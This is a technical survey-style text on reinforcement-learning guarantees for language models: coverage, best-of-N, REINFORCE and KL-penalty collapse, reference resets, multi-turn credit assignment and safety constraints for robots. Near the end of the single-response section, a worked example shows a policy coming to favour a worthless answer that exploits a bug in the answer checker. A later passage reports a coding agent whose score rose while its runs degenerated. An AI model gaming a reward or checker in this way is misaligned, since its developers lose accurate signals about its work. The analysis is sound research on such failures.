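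Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, so its success depends directly on coverage. If each response has a 1/6 chance of being optimal, 25 samples all miss with probability (5/6)^25, or about 1%. Over a mixture of prompts, the chance of failure is at most 𝒞/N. For the two prompts above, this bound guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% with 5,100 samples per prompt, although about 390 are enough.

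Best-of-N requires no training, but it has to generate N responses to every question and get a reward for each. Reinforcement learning should move that work into training. Huang and colleagues therefore call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs to come within ε of the best possible reward grows only polynomially with the base model's coverage, the complexity of the policy class and 1/ε. This is a modest standard, since best-of-N already achieves something similar without changing the model.

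### Few rewards, many samples

Rewards take time or money to obtain when people or slow proof checkers supply them, so *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) counts an algorithm's reward requests separately from the responses it samples. The paper studies linear softmax policies, which multiply the base model's probability of each response y to a prompt x by exp(θ·φ(x,y)/β) and rescale, where φ(x,y) is a vector of d features and θ is a vector of weights. The goal is to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the best such policy's probability to the base model's.

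Even with poor coverage, a learner may need few rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features and there is no noise, ten suitably varied comparisons determine all the weights, even if none of the responses is good. XPO, an earlier algorithm, needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards however bad the coverage is. But even when the learner knows the weights, it still has to find a response with the right features.

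Foster and colleagues proved that this search can be unavoidably expensive. In their example, one hidden response earns a high reward. The learner can try different values of θ until one points almost exactly in the right direction, which takes exponentially many tries in d. Or it can sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient. Unless the learner requests rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples is at least of order

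$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\big\}$$

where C is the largest coverage coefficient that the algorithm must handle. At β = 0.05 with 8,000 features, the first two terms are both about 22,000.

They also gave an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and a number of samples polynomial in the coverage coefficient:

1. Sample many pairs of responses from the base model. Request rewards only for a pair whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs do not cover.
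2. Estimate the reward weights by least squares from all the pairs with known rewards.
3. Sample a response from the base model and accept it with probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β). If it fails, sample again. In directions that the pairs from step 1 don't cover, treat the estimate as zero.
4. Request rewards for the accepted response and for an ordinary sample from the base model, add them to the data, and return to step 2.

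Having d features limits the number of new directions, so the set of pairs in step 1 stays small however many the algorithm samples. More computation improves the set without requiring more rewards. For ten features, β = ε = 0.1 and a maximum reward of 1, the bounds give about 10,000 rewards and 10^10 samples times the coverage coefficient, ignoring constants and logarithms. The final policy still draws from the base model and filters the results, so each response needs many samples even after training.

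Most training methods instead explore by changing the model's weights and then requesting a reward for whatever the new model writes. Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm limited to this kind of exploration can match SpannerSampling in both rewards requested and running time, whatever loss function it uses. The proof relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for algorithms that use random numbers.

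The restriction matters when informative responses are rare. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the base model's responses is informative. SpannerSampling can discard the others and request a single reward. An algorithm that must request a reward for every response it samples needs 10,000 rewards on average to find an informative one, unless it finds weights that make informative responses common. In the proof, finding such weights amounts to satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible. The proof concerns a worst case, so training-time exploration may do much better on ordinary tasks.

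### How the reward can rise while coverage collapses

Good initial coverage is not enough for REINFORCE, because the algorithm learns from responses sampled from the *current* policy. Huang and colleagues constructed an example with one prompt and three kinds of response. The best response earns 1 and has a starting probability of 1/6. The second-best earns 1 − 3ε and starts at 1/3. Many other responses earn 0 and have a combined starting probability of 1/2. The policy is a softmax with a separate score for each response, and its initial coverage is 6.

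With exact gradients, each update raises a response's score in proportion to π(y)(r(y) − J), where J is the policy's average reward. If ε = 0.001, the runner-up earns 0.997 and J starts at 0.499. The gradient is then 0.084 for the best response and 0.166 for the runner-up. The runner-up's score rises about twice as fast only because the policy chooses it twice as often. The update makes the runner-up even more likely and widens its lead over the best response.

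Let w₁ and w₂ be the exponentials of the two scores, scaled to start at 1 and 2. If the reward gap is tiny and there are very many worthless responses, 1/w₁ − 1/w₂ stays at its initial value of 1/2. The best response's weight can then never exceed 2, while the runner-up's grows without limit. For ε = 0.001, a step size of 0.2 and no KL penalty, training goes approximately as follows:

| Gradient steps | Average reward | Probability of the runner-up | Probability of the best response | Coverage |
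|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.499 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 240 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 54 |
| 1,800 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 17,000 | 0.9967 | 0.9995 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |

By the last row, the runner-up's score is still rising about 450 times as fast as the best response's. To come within 0.001 of the optimum, the policy would have to reduce the runner-up's probability to a third or less. Huang and colleagues proved that this takes at least

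$$\frac{2}{315\,\alpha}\,e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$$

steps of size α, which is more than 10^25 here. Best-of-N finds the best response 99% of the time with 25 samples from the original model.

An inequality from earlier convergence proofs allows for this behaviour:

$$J^{*} - J(\pi) \;\le\; c\,\Big\|\frac{\pi^{*}}{\pi}\Big\|_{\infty}\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|$$

The middle factor is the largest ratio of an optimal policy's probabilities to the current policy's. The corresponding factor in the linear-quadratic control problem was constant, but here it grows from 6 to 5,000 during training, so a tiny gradient no longer implies a nearly optimal policy.

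The stalled policy in this example still earns a reward of 0.997, so the enormous number of steps is needed only to gain the last 0.003. The theorem describes a reward gap that keeps shrinking, and it doesn't show that training stalls for that long when the best response is much better. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/16 for the best response. REINFORCE reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps, which is slow but feasible.

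The example also depends on partial credit. If every response is either right or wrong, the average reward on a prompt equals the probability of an optimal response, so one cannot rise while the other falls. Over several prompts, however, coverage can still worsen as the average reward rises. Suppose training changes a model's success rates on two problems from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.01. The average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.48, while coverage worsens from 6 to about 50. Huang and colleagues' proof does not cover this trade-off because it uses a single prompt.

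### Why a penalty towards the base model does not prevent collapse

A KL penalty towards the base model may do little to protect coverage, because it must be weak enough to let the policy reach the desired reward. In the example, the policy that maximises the penalised objective makes the best response (1/2)e^(3ε/β) times as likely as the runner-up. Coming within ε of the optimum requires a ratio of at least 2, so the penalty coefficient β cannot exceed 3ε/ln 4, or about 0.002 at ε = 0.001.

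A penalty this weak does little to prevent the collapse. It averages the divergence over the responses that the policy writes, so abandoning a response adds little to it. Its effect on the best response's score is also proportional to that response's probability, so it shrinks as the response becomes rare. In the theorem, coverage deteriorates to at least e^(1/(4√ε))/7 under any penalty that still allows the policy to reach and keep the target reward. At ε = 0.0001, this is about 10 billion, and with a step size of 0.2 the policy needs at least 57 billion steps.

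A strong penalty would keep coverage close to 6. At β = 1, the best penalised policy is easy to reach but far from optimal. It chooses the best response 24% of the time, compared with 17% for the base model, and earns 0.73 points.

### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the strong penalty but repeatedly replace the policy it refers to. Their Approximate Policy Mirror Descent starts from the base model and repeats two steps:

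1. Make the current policy π_t the new reference.
2. Train the next policy to approximate the one that maximises reward minus (1/η) times the KL divergence from π_t.

If every round reaches its target exactly, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π_base(y|x) exp(tηr(x,y)), and its reward is within ln 𝒞_base/(ηt) of the optimum. The probability of an optimal response never falls. In the example with ε = 0.001 and η = 1, the policy comes within 0.001 of the optimum after 463 rounds, although the bound guarantees this only after 1,792.

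In theory, one round with η = 463 would give the same policy, as the previous section explained for repeated updates, but rounds with η = 1 are easier for gradient ascent. With η = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the target changes any response's probability by at most a factor of e, about 2.72. For the linear softmax policies that Huang and colleagues analyse, a strong enough penalty also keeps the policy near both the reference and the target throughout the round. The troublesome ratio in the gradient inequality therefore stays below a constant, and gradient ascent makes steady progress.

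Real training only approximates each target, and the errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues proved that convergence survives if the KL divergence from each new policy to its target is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}\,T^2 \ln(eT)}$$

where T is the number of rounds. The final policy is then within ln(2𝒞_base)/(ηT) of the best possible reward. With 𝒞_base = 6 and η = 1, coming within 0.01 takes 249 rounds, each with an error below about 6 × 10⁻⁹. On at least 80% of prompts, every policy along the way produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did.

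This tolerance is so strict that a developer who takes one to four gradient steps per round is unlikely to meet it. The remedy did work under looser conditions in the experiment with rewards of 1 and 0.8. REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99, while resetting the reference every 100 steps took 2,911 and resetting it every 10 steps took 520. Both methods used exact gradients on a problem with 102 possible responses, so the comparison leaves out sampling noise and neural networks.

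### Which training algorithms have the guarantee

Huang and colleagues applied this framework to simplified versions of several algorithms that developers use. Their complete convergence proofs assume linear softmax policies over fixed features and a reward that is linear in the same features. The bounds below omit constants, logarithms and the scale of the features and rewards. In these bounds, C is the base model's coverage, d is the number of features and |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

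| Algorithm | What it does in each round | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | Raises the reward minus the KL penalty, reusing one batch | C/ε³ | Cd/ε³ |
| PPO-Lite | Does the same with clipped ratios | No general bound | C ln\|Π\|/ε³ |
| KimiPO | Fits changes in log probability to rewards minus their mean | C^(5/4)/ε^(7/2) | C^(5/4)d/ε^(7/2) |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | Fits differences between two responses to differences in reward | C/ε³ | C/ε³ |

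At C = 6 and ε = 0.01, the first bound is about 6 million gradient steps, which is impractical for a large model. However, this bound grows polynomially, while the bound for REINFORCE grows exponentially.

PPO-NoClip and PPO-Lite are simplified versions of both PPO and GRPO. They use raw rewards, without PPO's learned value function or GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The result for PPO-Lite covers any finite policy class, including nonlinear ones, that contains every round's target, but it assumes an optimiser that solves each round nearly perfectly. Clipping helps in PPO-Lite by limiting the noise from responses with very large ratios. The theorem's clipping range is 0.14 to 7.4, far wider than the 0.8 to 1.2 in the example above. Nobody has shown that clipping alone, without the KL penalty, preserves coverage.

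KimiPO follows the method that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. For each sampled response, it adjusts the model until

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \;\approx\; r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)$$

where r̄ is the average reward for that prompt. The exact target requires a slightly larger baseline than the average, and this error is why KimiPO needs a stronger penalty and more rounds. Rebel-OnPolicy avoids the error by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which cancels the baseline. The version of KimiPO in the theorem also uses ordinary gradient descent instead of the optimiser that trained K2.

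The reference policy in these formulas makes a large difference. Online DPO, a related method, also compares pairs of responses sampled from the current model, but it keeps the base model as its reference. Huang and colleagues point out that it has the same solution as the objective with a fixed penalty, and so is prone to the same collapse. DeepSeek's training recipes reset the reference periodically. Others, such as DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, have no KL penalty and are not covered by the guarantee, although these two produced successful reasoning models.

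### Does training go beyond the base model?

These theorems explain how training can make a response common if the base model already produces it occasionally. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning does more than this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Trained models did better with a single attempt, but their base models did better when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods mostly make a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already produce.

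The example with two right-or-wrong problems shows how both findings can hold at once. Before training, the success rates are 0.5 and 0.1, so a hundred attempts at either problem almost always include a correct one. After training, the rates are 0.95 and 0.01, and a hundred attempts at the harder problem include a correct one only 63% of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.48, while average pass@100 falls from nearly 1 to 0.82. A loss of coverage on hard problems would therefore produce the pattern that Yue and colleagues found, but the pattern doesn't establish that the mechanism in Huang and colleagues' proof caused it.

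*ProRL* (2025) reported the opposite result after much longer training on a more varied set of tasks. The trained model outperformed its base model over a wide range of k, and it solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. The method periodically reset the reference policy, because a KL penalty towards a fixed reference had come to dominate the loss and slow down learning. This agrees with the theory, but longer training and more varied tasks could also explain the improvement.

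A base model may also be able to solve a problem even if every sampled attempt fails. If it succeeds once in 500 attempts on average, 256 attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. Better evidence comes from tasks where researchers control what the model knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of invented functions for transforming strings. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two functions, and it learned to apply longer combinations that had not appeared in training.

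The theorems are compatible with both sides. A softmax policy gives every response some probability, so no response is impossible, but one with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will never appear in a training batch. Practising on easier problems updates the same parameters, which may make that response more likely long before the model first samples it. The bounds for linear softmax policies allow such transfer between prompts, but they still depend on the base model's coverage averaged over every prompt, including the hardest, so they don't explain how training on easy problems could make hard ones tractable. Huang and colleagues leave open when training can do more than amplify what the base model already does.

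### Frozen features, long responses and faulty rewards

Linear softmax policies correspond to a network with frozen features, where training changes only the weights on top of them. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that large models train approximately this way. If training changes the features, however, the convexity arguments behind the gradient-step bounds no longer apply. The assumption that the reward is linear in the pretrained features is just as demanding, because a network may have excellent features for grammar and none that distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one.

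Treating a response as a single action also ignores its length. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of about 21,000. PPO-Lite clips at the level of whole responses, so it would stop such an update long before the increase became that large. An agent that uses tools has a further problem, because its environment responds between its actions.

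All of these results also assume that the reward is correct. An "optimal" response is whichever one scores highest, even if it exploits a bug in the program that checks the answers. Developers often penalise the policy for moving away from the original base model, to discourage it from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. Resetting the reference removes the obstacle to learning, but it also removes this protection.

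Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and has a base probability of 0.1, while a worthless answer that exploits a flaw in the checker scores 1.1 and has a base probability of one in a million. After one exact update with β = 0.1, the worthless answer is still about 37,000 times less likely than the correct one. After ten updates with resets, it is about a fifth as likely. After twenty, it is nearly 5,000 times more likely, and the policy is close to optimal for the reward it was given.

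## Do the guarantees survive many turns of interaction?

The guarantees hold only partly over many turns of interaction. Researchers have proved that some algorithms still reach an optimal policy, but the proofs assume exact advantages. The main proof also assumes that the agent's tools behave predictably and that each turn has its own policy.

The theorems for a single response treat the task as a contextual bandit, but an agent that repairs software writes a command, sees the result and writes another. The result can be random. For example, a search may return different pages each time. The agent also sees only part of its environment, so its state has to be the whole history. Often the only reward arrives at the end, and the algorithm has to determine which of many decisions led to it, a problem called credit assignment.

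### Tokens or turns as actions

A token-level model treats each token as an action, while a turn-level model treats each complete response as one. An agent that writes ten responses of 500 tokens makes 5,000 decisions in the token-level model and ten in the turn-level model, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of those ten has 50,000^500 options. Hu, Fu and colleagues point out in *SeeUPO* (2026) that a turn-level model with many turns is an ordinary MDP, in which the environment's reply determines the next state.

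In the token-level model, writing a token adds only that token to the text, but between responses a block of outside text arrives all at once. According to *Turn-PPO* (2025), this makes it harder to train the critic, the network that PPO uses to estimate values. *VETTA* (2026) trains a small critic to estimate values at both levels.

Long histories cause another problem because developers often shorten or summarise the history while the agent is acting, then train on the full version. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *RTPO* that this distorts the probability ratio in PPO and GRPO. For example, a token with a probability of 0.5 given the summary and 0.4 given the full history has a ratio of 0.8, the usual clipping limit, before training has changed anything. In their question-answering experiments, GRPO's average ratio started at about 0.8.

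### How a group average misjudges a turn

When a run has many turns, GRPO gives each of them the same score, which is the run's reward minus the group's average. Leave aside its division by the standard deviation and suppose there is no discounting. Hu and colleagues derive the error as follows:

1. Given the state s_t and the action a_t at turn t, the run's average reward is Q(s_t, a_t).
2. In a large group, the average reward approaches V(s_0), the value of the starting state.
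3. The average score for the turn is therefore

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0) = A(s_t,a_t) + \big[V(s_t) - V(s_0)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the group-average bias. More runs do not remove it.

Suppose a coding agent is equally likely to open the right file or the wrong one. Its chance of success is 0.9 after the right file and 0.1 after the wrong one, so its chance at the start is 0.5. After the wrong file, an average second action has an advantage of 0 but scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. After the right file, a poor action that lowers the chance of success to 0.8 has an advantage of −0.1 but scores 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3.

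*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same bias and adds a term for rewards the agent has already received. If the first turn earned 0.3 points, every later turn's score rises by 0.3.

### Which updates tolerate the bias

This bias does not change REINFORCE's expected gradient, because it is the same for every action in a state. Suppose that after opening the wrong file, the agent is equally likely to try a repair that works 20% of the time or one that never works. The true advantages are 0.1 and −0.1, and the group-average scores are −0.3 and −0.5. The action probabilities must add up to one, so the expected gradient depends only on the gap between the two actions' scores, which is 0.2 either way. *ProCredit* (2026) likewise notes that the average reward of the *other* runs is a valid baseline for every turn.

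However, using the group average as the baseline makes the updates noisier. A run from this state succeeds 10% of the time, and the average squared score is 0.25 with the group average as the baseline, compared with 0.09 with the state's own value.

Hu and colleagues examined which combinations of advantage estimate and update rule guarantee monotonic improvement and convergence. RLOO combines REINFORCE with a group average, and GSPO is a version of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of tokens. Their conclusions were:

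| Advantage estimate | Update | Example | One response | Many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned critic | Clipped | PPO | Yes, with a perfect critic | Yes, with a perfect critic |
| Group average | REINFORCE | RLOO | Yes, without discounting | No |
| Group average | Clipped by token | GRPO | No | No |
| Group average | Clipped by response | GSPO | Yes, without dividing by the group's standard deviation | No |

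They found no existing algorithm that combines a learned critic with REINFORCE.

The paper judges RLOO more harshly than its own theorem warrants. The theorem covers any task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, including tasks with many turns. The paper argues that multi-turn training rarely meets the no-discounting condition, but developers who give one reward at the end can choose not to discount. A bigger weakness is that the proof treats each REINFORCE update as a complete policy improvement step, whereas real gradient steps are much smaller.

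Hu and colleagues' argument against clipped updates has a more serious problem. In their example, a good action has an advantage of 2 and a bad one has an advantage of −5, and a bias of 10 turns these into scores of 12 and 5. They conclude that the update raises the bad action's probability by up to 20% because its score is positive. But the two probabilities sum to one, so they cannot both rise. Advantages average zero under the current policy, so the good action must start with a probability of 5/7. The clipped objective is highest when that probability rises to 6/7, which halves the bad action's probability and improves the policy.

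This holds more generally. As with a single response, the clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped one, which here equals the new policy's expected advantage plus the bias. Under the old policy, the clipped objective equals the bias. So if an update raises the clipped objective in a state, the new policy's expected advantage there is positive.

The classical policy improvement result shows that the return cannot fall if the objective does not fall in any state. The bias therefore does not break the guarantee when the algorithm can set the policy separately in each state, as Hu and colleagues assume in their proof. They count the bias as part of the penalty for changing the policy, but it is a constant, so it does not affect which policy maximises the objective.

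With a shared network, the average objective can rise while the policy gets worse in some states, so the return may fall. This can also happen in PPO with exact advantages.

PPO's own guarantee requires a critic that knows the exact value of every history. Hu and colleagues proved that the error in PPO's advantage estimate is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma-2\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma\lambda}\;\epsilon_{\max}$$

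where ε_max is the critic's largest error and λ controls how far the estimate relies on observed rewards instead of the critic. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a critic that is wrong by up to 0.1 can misjudge an advantage by 0.18, enough to make a good action look bad. Part of this error comes from misjudging the states that each action leads to, so it can differ between actions and does not cancel as the group-average bias does.

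### Updating the last turn first

Hu and colleagues propose SeeUPO, an algorithm that needs no critic. It treats each turn as a separate agent and updates these agents in order from the last turn to the first. This is backward induction, the standard way to solve a decision problem with a fixed number of steps.

Suppose an agent can guess at a repair, which works half the time, or read the error log first. After reading the log, it chooses between a repair that always works and one that never does, and it currently picks the right one 20% of the time. Reading the log is therefore worth 0.2, so updating the first turn now would favour guessing. If the agent first learns to pick the right repair, reading the log becomes worth 1 and is the better choice.

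In practice, each update changes the policy only a little:

1. Score each run by its reward minus the group's average.
2. Use these scores to update the last turn with a clipped objective.
3. Multiply each run's score by the ratio of the new to the old probability of its last response.
4. Update the previous turn with the new scores, and continue back to the first turn.

The multiplication in step 3 estimates the value of an earlier choice under the changed later policy. If the probability of the right repair rises from 20% to 24%, runs in which the agent read the log and chose that repair count 1.2 times as much. The estimated value of reading the log rises to 0.24, which is still below 0.5, so the agent's first-turn policy keeps shifting towards guessing. If the probability of the right repair grew by a fifth every round, the estimated value of reading the log would not exceed that of guessing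 until the sixth round. Until then, the agent would read the log less often each round, which would give it fewer chances to learn which repair works.

Hu and colleagues proved that SeeUPO never makes the policy worse and that any policy it converges to is optimal. The proof assumes accurate advantages, but in their experiments they estimated each average from eight runs, which gives a standard error of 0.18 if half the runs succeed.

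The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the task and the agent's own responses, so it does not cover users who answer unpredictably or websites that change. Backward induction can handle random results by averaging over them, as value iteration does, but this proof does not include them.

Each turn must also have its own policy. The experiments used one network for all turns, so updating the policy for the first turn could undo what the agent had just learned about the last turn. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that a large network has enough capacity to behave differently at each turn. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that updating the policy for one turn leaves the policies for other turns unchanged.

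Finally, the theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit and gives no rate. On a single prompt, REINFORCE also converges in the limit but can be exponentially slow.

### Results on AppWorld and BFCL v4

Hu and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps through code, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which tests function calls. Each run had at most ten steps. The table gives the average success rate over both benchmarks, with four attempts per task:

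| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No RL training | 30.22% | 15.16% |
| PPO | 39.42% | 42.77% |
| GRPO | 42.43% | 40.89% |
| GSPO | 39.32% | 37.44% |
| SeeUPO | 60.80% | 53.07% |

These are large gains. Training Qwen2.5 on AppWorld also collapsed with GRPO and GSPO, but not with SeeUPO. SeeUPO took about one and a half times as long per training step, but used half as many processors as PPO.

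Comparisons between versions of SeeUPO, all run on Qwen3-14B, support the theory less strongly. The version that updates the first turn first has no proof of optimality, yet it scored 55.20%. That is 13 points above GRPO, or about 70% of SeeUPO's full lead over it. The version that updates turns in random order scored 42.29%, about the same as GRPO, even though the multi-agent theory behind SeeUPO guarantees monotonic improvement for random orders.

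How the advantages were scaled mattered just as much. SeeUPO scored 47.08% with the unscaled advantages that the theory uses, and 60.80%, the headline result, when they were normalised over the whole batch. In theory, batch normalisation does not change which policy is best, so the extra 14 points must come from how the optimiser behaves in practice or from chance. Normalising within each group, which Hu and colleagues say breaks the guarantee, gave 60.28%.

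### Other convergence results from 2026

Li and colleagues' algorithm, RTPO, also updates the last turn first, but it collects new runs for each update. It restores the environment to the start of a turn, lets the agent try several responses from there, and compares their final rewards. All the responses start from the same state, so the group-average bias disappears. However, the environment must allow such restarts, and a ten-turn run with seven comparisons per turn requires 70 partial reruns.

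The theorem guarantees convergence to an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and responses, the agent explores enough, and the policies for later turns stay fixed while it learns an earlier one. RTPO uses a single network for all turns, so the last condition again fails in practice.

With Qwen3-8B, RTPO averaged 61.66 on eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 57.68 for SeeUPO and 53.71 for GRPO. RTPO's average is about 7% higher than SeeUPO's. Li and colleagues report a 10.76% improvement because they subtracted SeeUPO's percentage gain over the untrained model from RTPO's. When every method received the full history, which isolates the effect of credit assignment, RTPO scored 79.13 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 78.15 for the best competing method and 76.33 for SeeUPO.

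*SAT* (2026) proves a monotonic-improvement bound for several language models updated one after another. It subtracts the following penalty from the estimated gain, along with a term for estimation error:

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,A_{\max}\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}}$$

A_max is the largest possible advantage, and D is the largest divergence in any state. By Pinsker's inequality, the gain can't exceed 2A_max√(D/2)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the penalty is nine times this maximum gain, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement, however small the step. TRPO's bound avoids this problem because its penalty shrinks with the square of the change in the policy.

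### Why multi-turn training collapses

In experiments, multi-turn training often improves a policy for a while and then ruins it. *RAGEN* (2025) describes an "Echo Trap", in which agents that began with varied reasoning ended up repeating fixed phrases. The spread of rewards often became unstable before the average reward fell, and when the gradient spiked, training collapsed and did not recover. This happened with PPO too, so its guarantee, which assumes a perfect critic, did not prevent collapse in practice.

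Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a form of collapse that entropy, the usual measure of variety, does not detect. The model still writes varied reasoning for each task, but the reasoning no longer depends on the task. They detect this by checking which task in a batch makes a given piece of reasoning most likely. If the reasoning is unrelated to the task it was written for, that task ranks first only by chance, or 1.56% of the time with 64 tasks.

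They attribute this to a weak reward signal. The reward part of the gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards for a task. That standard deviation is 0.5 if the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 0.1 if it succeeds once in 100 attempts. The KL penalty and the bonus for varied output don't shrink with it, so when it is small they dominate the update and push the reasoning for every task in the same direction.

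To test this, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on tasks with different amounts of reward variation, and performance fell steadily as the variation decreased. Training only on the tasks with the most variation raised PPO's average score on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The benefit disappeared in a navigation task when the researchers made most movements random, because rewards then varied through luck as well as skill.

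Other researchers have proposed different causes. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines when the total credit for tool calls becomes negative, and how retries after failures contribute. For example, suppose a successful run contains two tool calls, each scored +0.5, and a failed run contains six, each scored −0.5. The total credit for tool calls is then −2, even if every call was sensible. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes the collapse to updates that make the tokens controlling tool use far too likely, and finds that alternating RL with supervised training is more stable. A survey, *Deep Research* (2025), describes a method that discards runs with "void turns", which often result from malformed output. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) lists further explanations, including overlap between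 successful and failed runs, which can lead training to suppress correct actions. These causes may act together, and none of the convergence theorems above models them.

Developers therefore rely on monitoring. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents on runs of more than 75 tool-use turns. When output variety keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes with a larger bonus for variety and a lower learning rate.

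An agent's score can rise while its behaviour gets worse. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a coding agent whose validation score rose from 29.71 to 33.28 while its average number of turns doubled to 76 and its degenerate runs rose from 23 to 194. A guarantee of monotonic improvement would not have prevented this, because it covers only the reward. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that training mainly improves recovery from errors, not the quality of each action, and warns that trained agents may perform inconsistently when their turn limit changes.

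## Which safety guarantees can a deployed policy have?

A safety filter can keep a robot out of danger at every moment, whatever its policy proposes, but the guarantee holds only if the information about the robot and its surroundings is correct. Training under a safety constraint gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average harm. Both approaches are hard to extend to agents that act through software or language.

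### Average harm, probability of harm and no harm

For a robot that clears glasses from tables, a limit on expected cost might allow an average of 0.1 broken glasses per shift. The robot can meet this limit by breaking one glass in every tenth shift, or ten glasses in every hundredth. A limit on the probability of violation might require 99% of shifts to pass without a breakage. Only the second pattern meets this limit. The strictest guarantee is that the robot never breaks a glass.

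Constrained MDPs express the limit on expected cost. The policy maximises its reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

where C is the cost of a step, such as 1 for a collision, and d is the limit. Discounting makes this weaker than it looks. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the sum, so a policy that collides at that step in every run still meets a limit of 0.01.

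*Constrained Policy Optimization* searches for such a policy in small steps. Each update maximises the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost below d and the average KL divergence from the current policy below δ. The estimates use the states that the current policy visits, as in TRPO, so the new policy may exceed the limit. Its expected cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

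Here ε_C is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 × ε_C. If a step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound is useless unless ε_C is below about 0.07. The algorithm also solves each update only approximately, replacing the reward and cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one (*TRC*, 2023).

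The guarantee therefore concerns the trained policy's average cost on the task its developers modelled. It doesn't rule out a collision in any particular run, and it doesn't cover a kitchen with different transition probabilities.

Other methods give more weight to bad runs. *TRC* limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is named after Cantelli's inequality, under which a cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a chance of at most σ²/(σ² + k²) of reaching μ + k, for any k > 0. For example, if the cost of a run averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it reaches 4 is at most 10%. The bound requires the true mean and standard deviation, which can also change when the environment does.

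### Control barrier functions

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot's motors. It changes a proposed action only when that action would break a safety condition. Developers need a model of how the robot moves and a description of the unsafe states, but they don't need to understand the policy's network, because the safety proof holds for any action the policy proposes.

One common design uses a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. As Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, define it, some action u must always be available that satisfies

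$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach danger quickly while it is far away, but it must slow down as h shrinks. At h = 0, the condition forbids any further decrease. A robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe. Among the actions that satisfy it, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's proposal.

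Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 m from an obstacle and can set its speed directly. Let h be its distance minus 0.2 m, and let α(h) = h per second. The condition then caps the robot's approach speed at h per second, which is 1 m/s at a distance of 1.2 m and 0.3 m/s at 0.5 m. If the policy proposes 0.25 m/s at 0.5 m, the filter does not change the action. If the policy always proposes full speed, a margin of 1 m shrinks to 5 cm after three seconds and never reaches zero.

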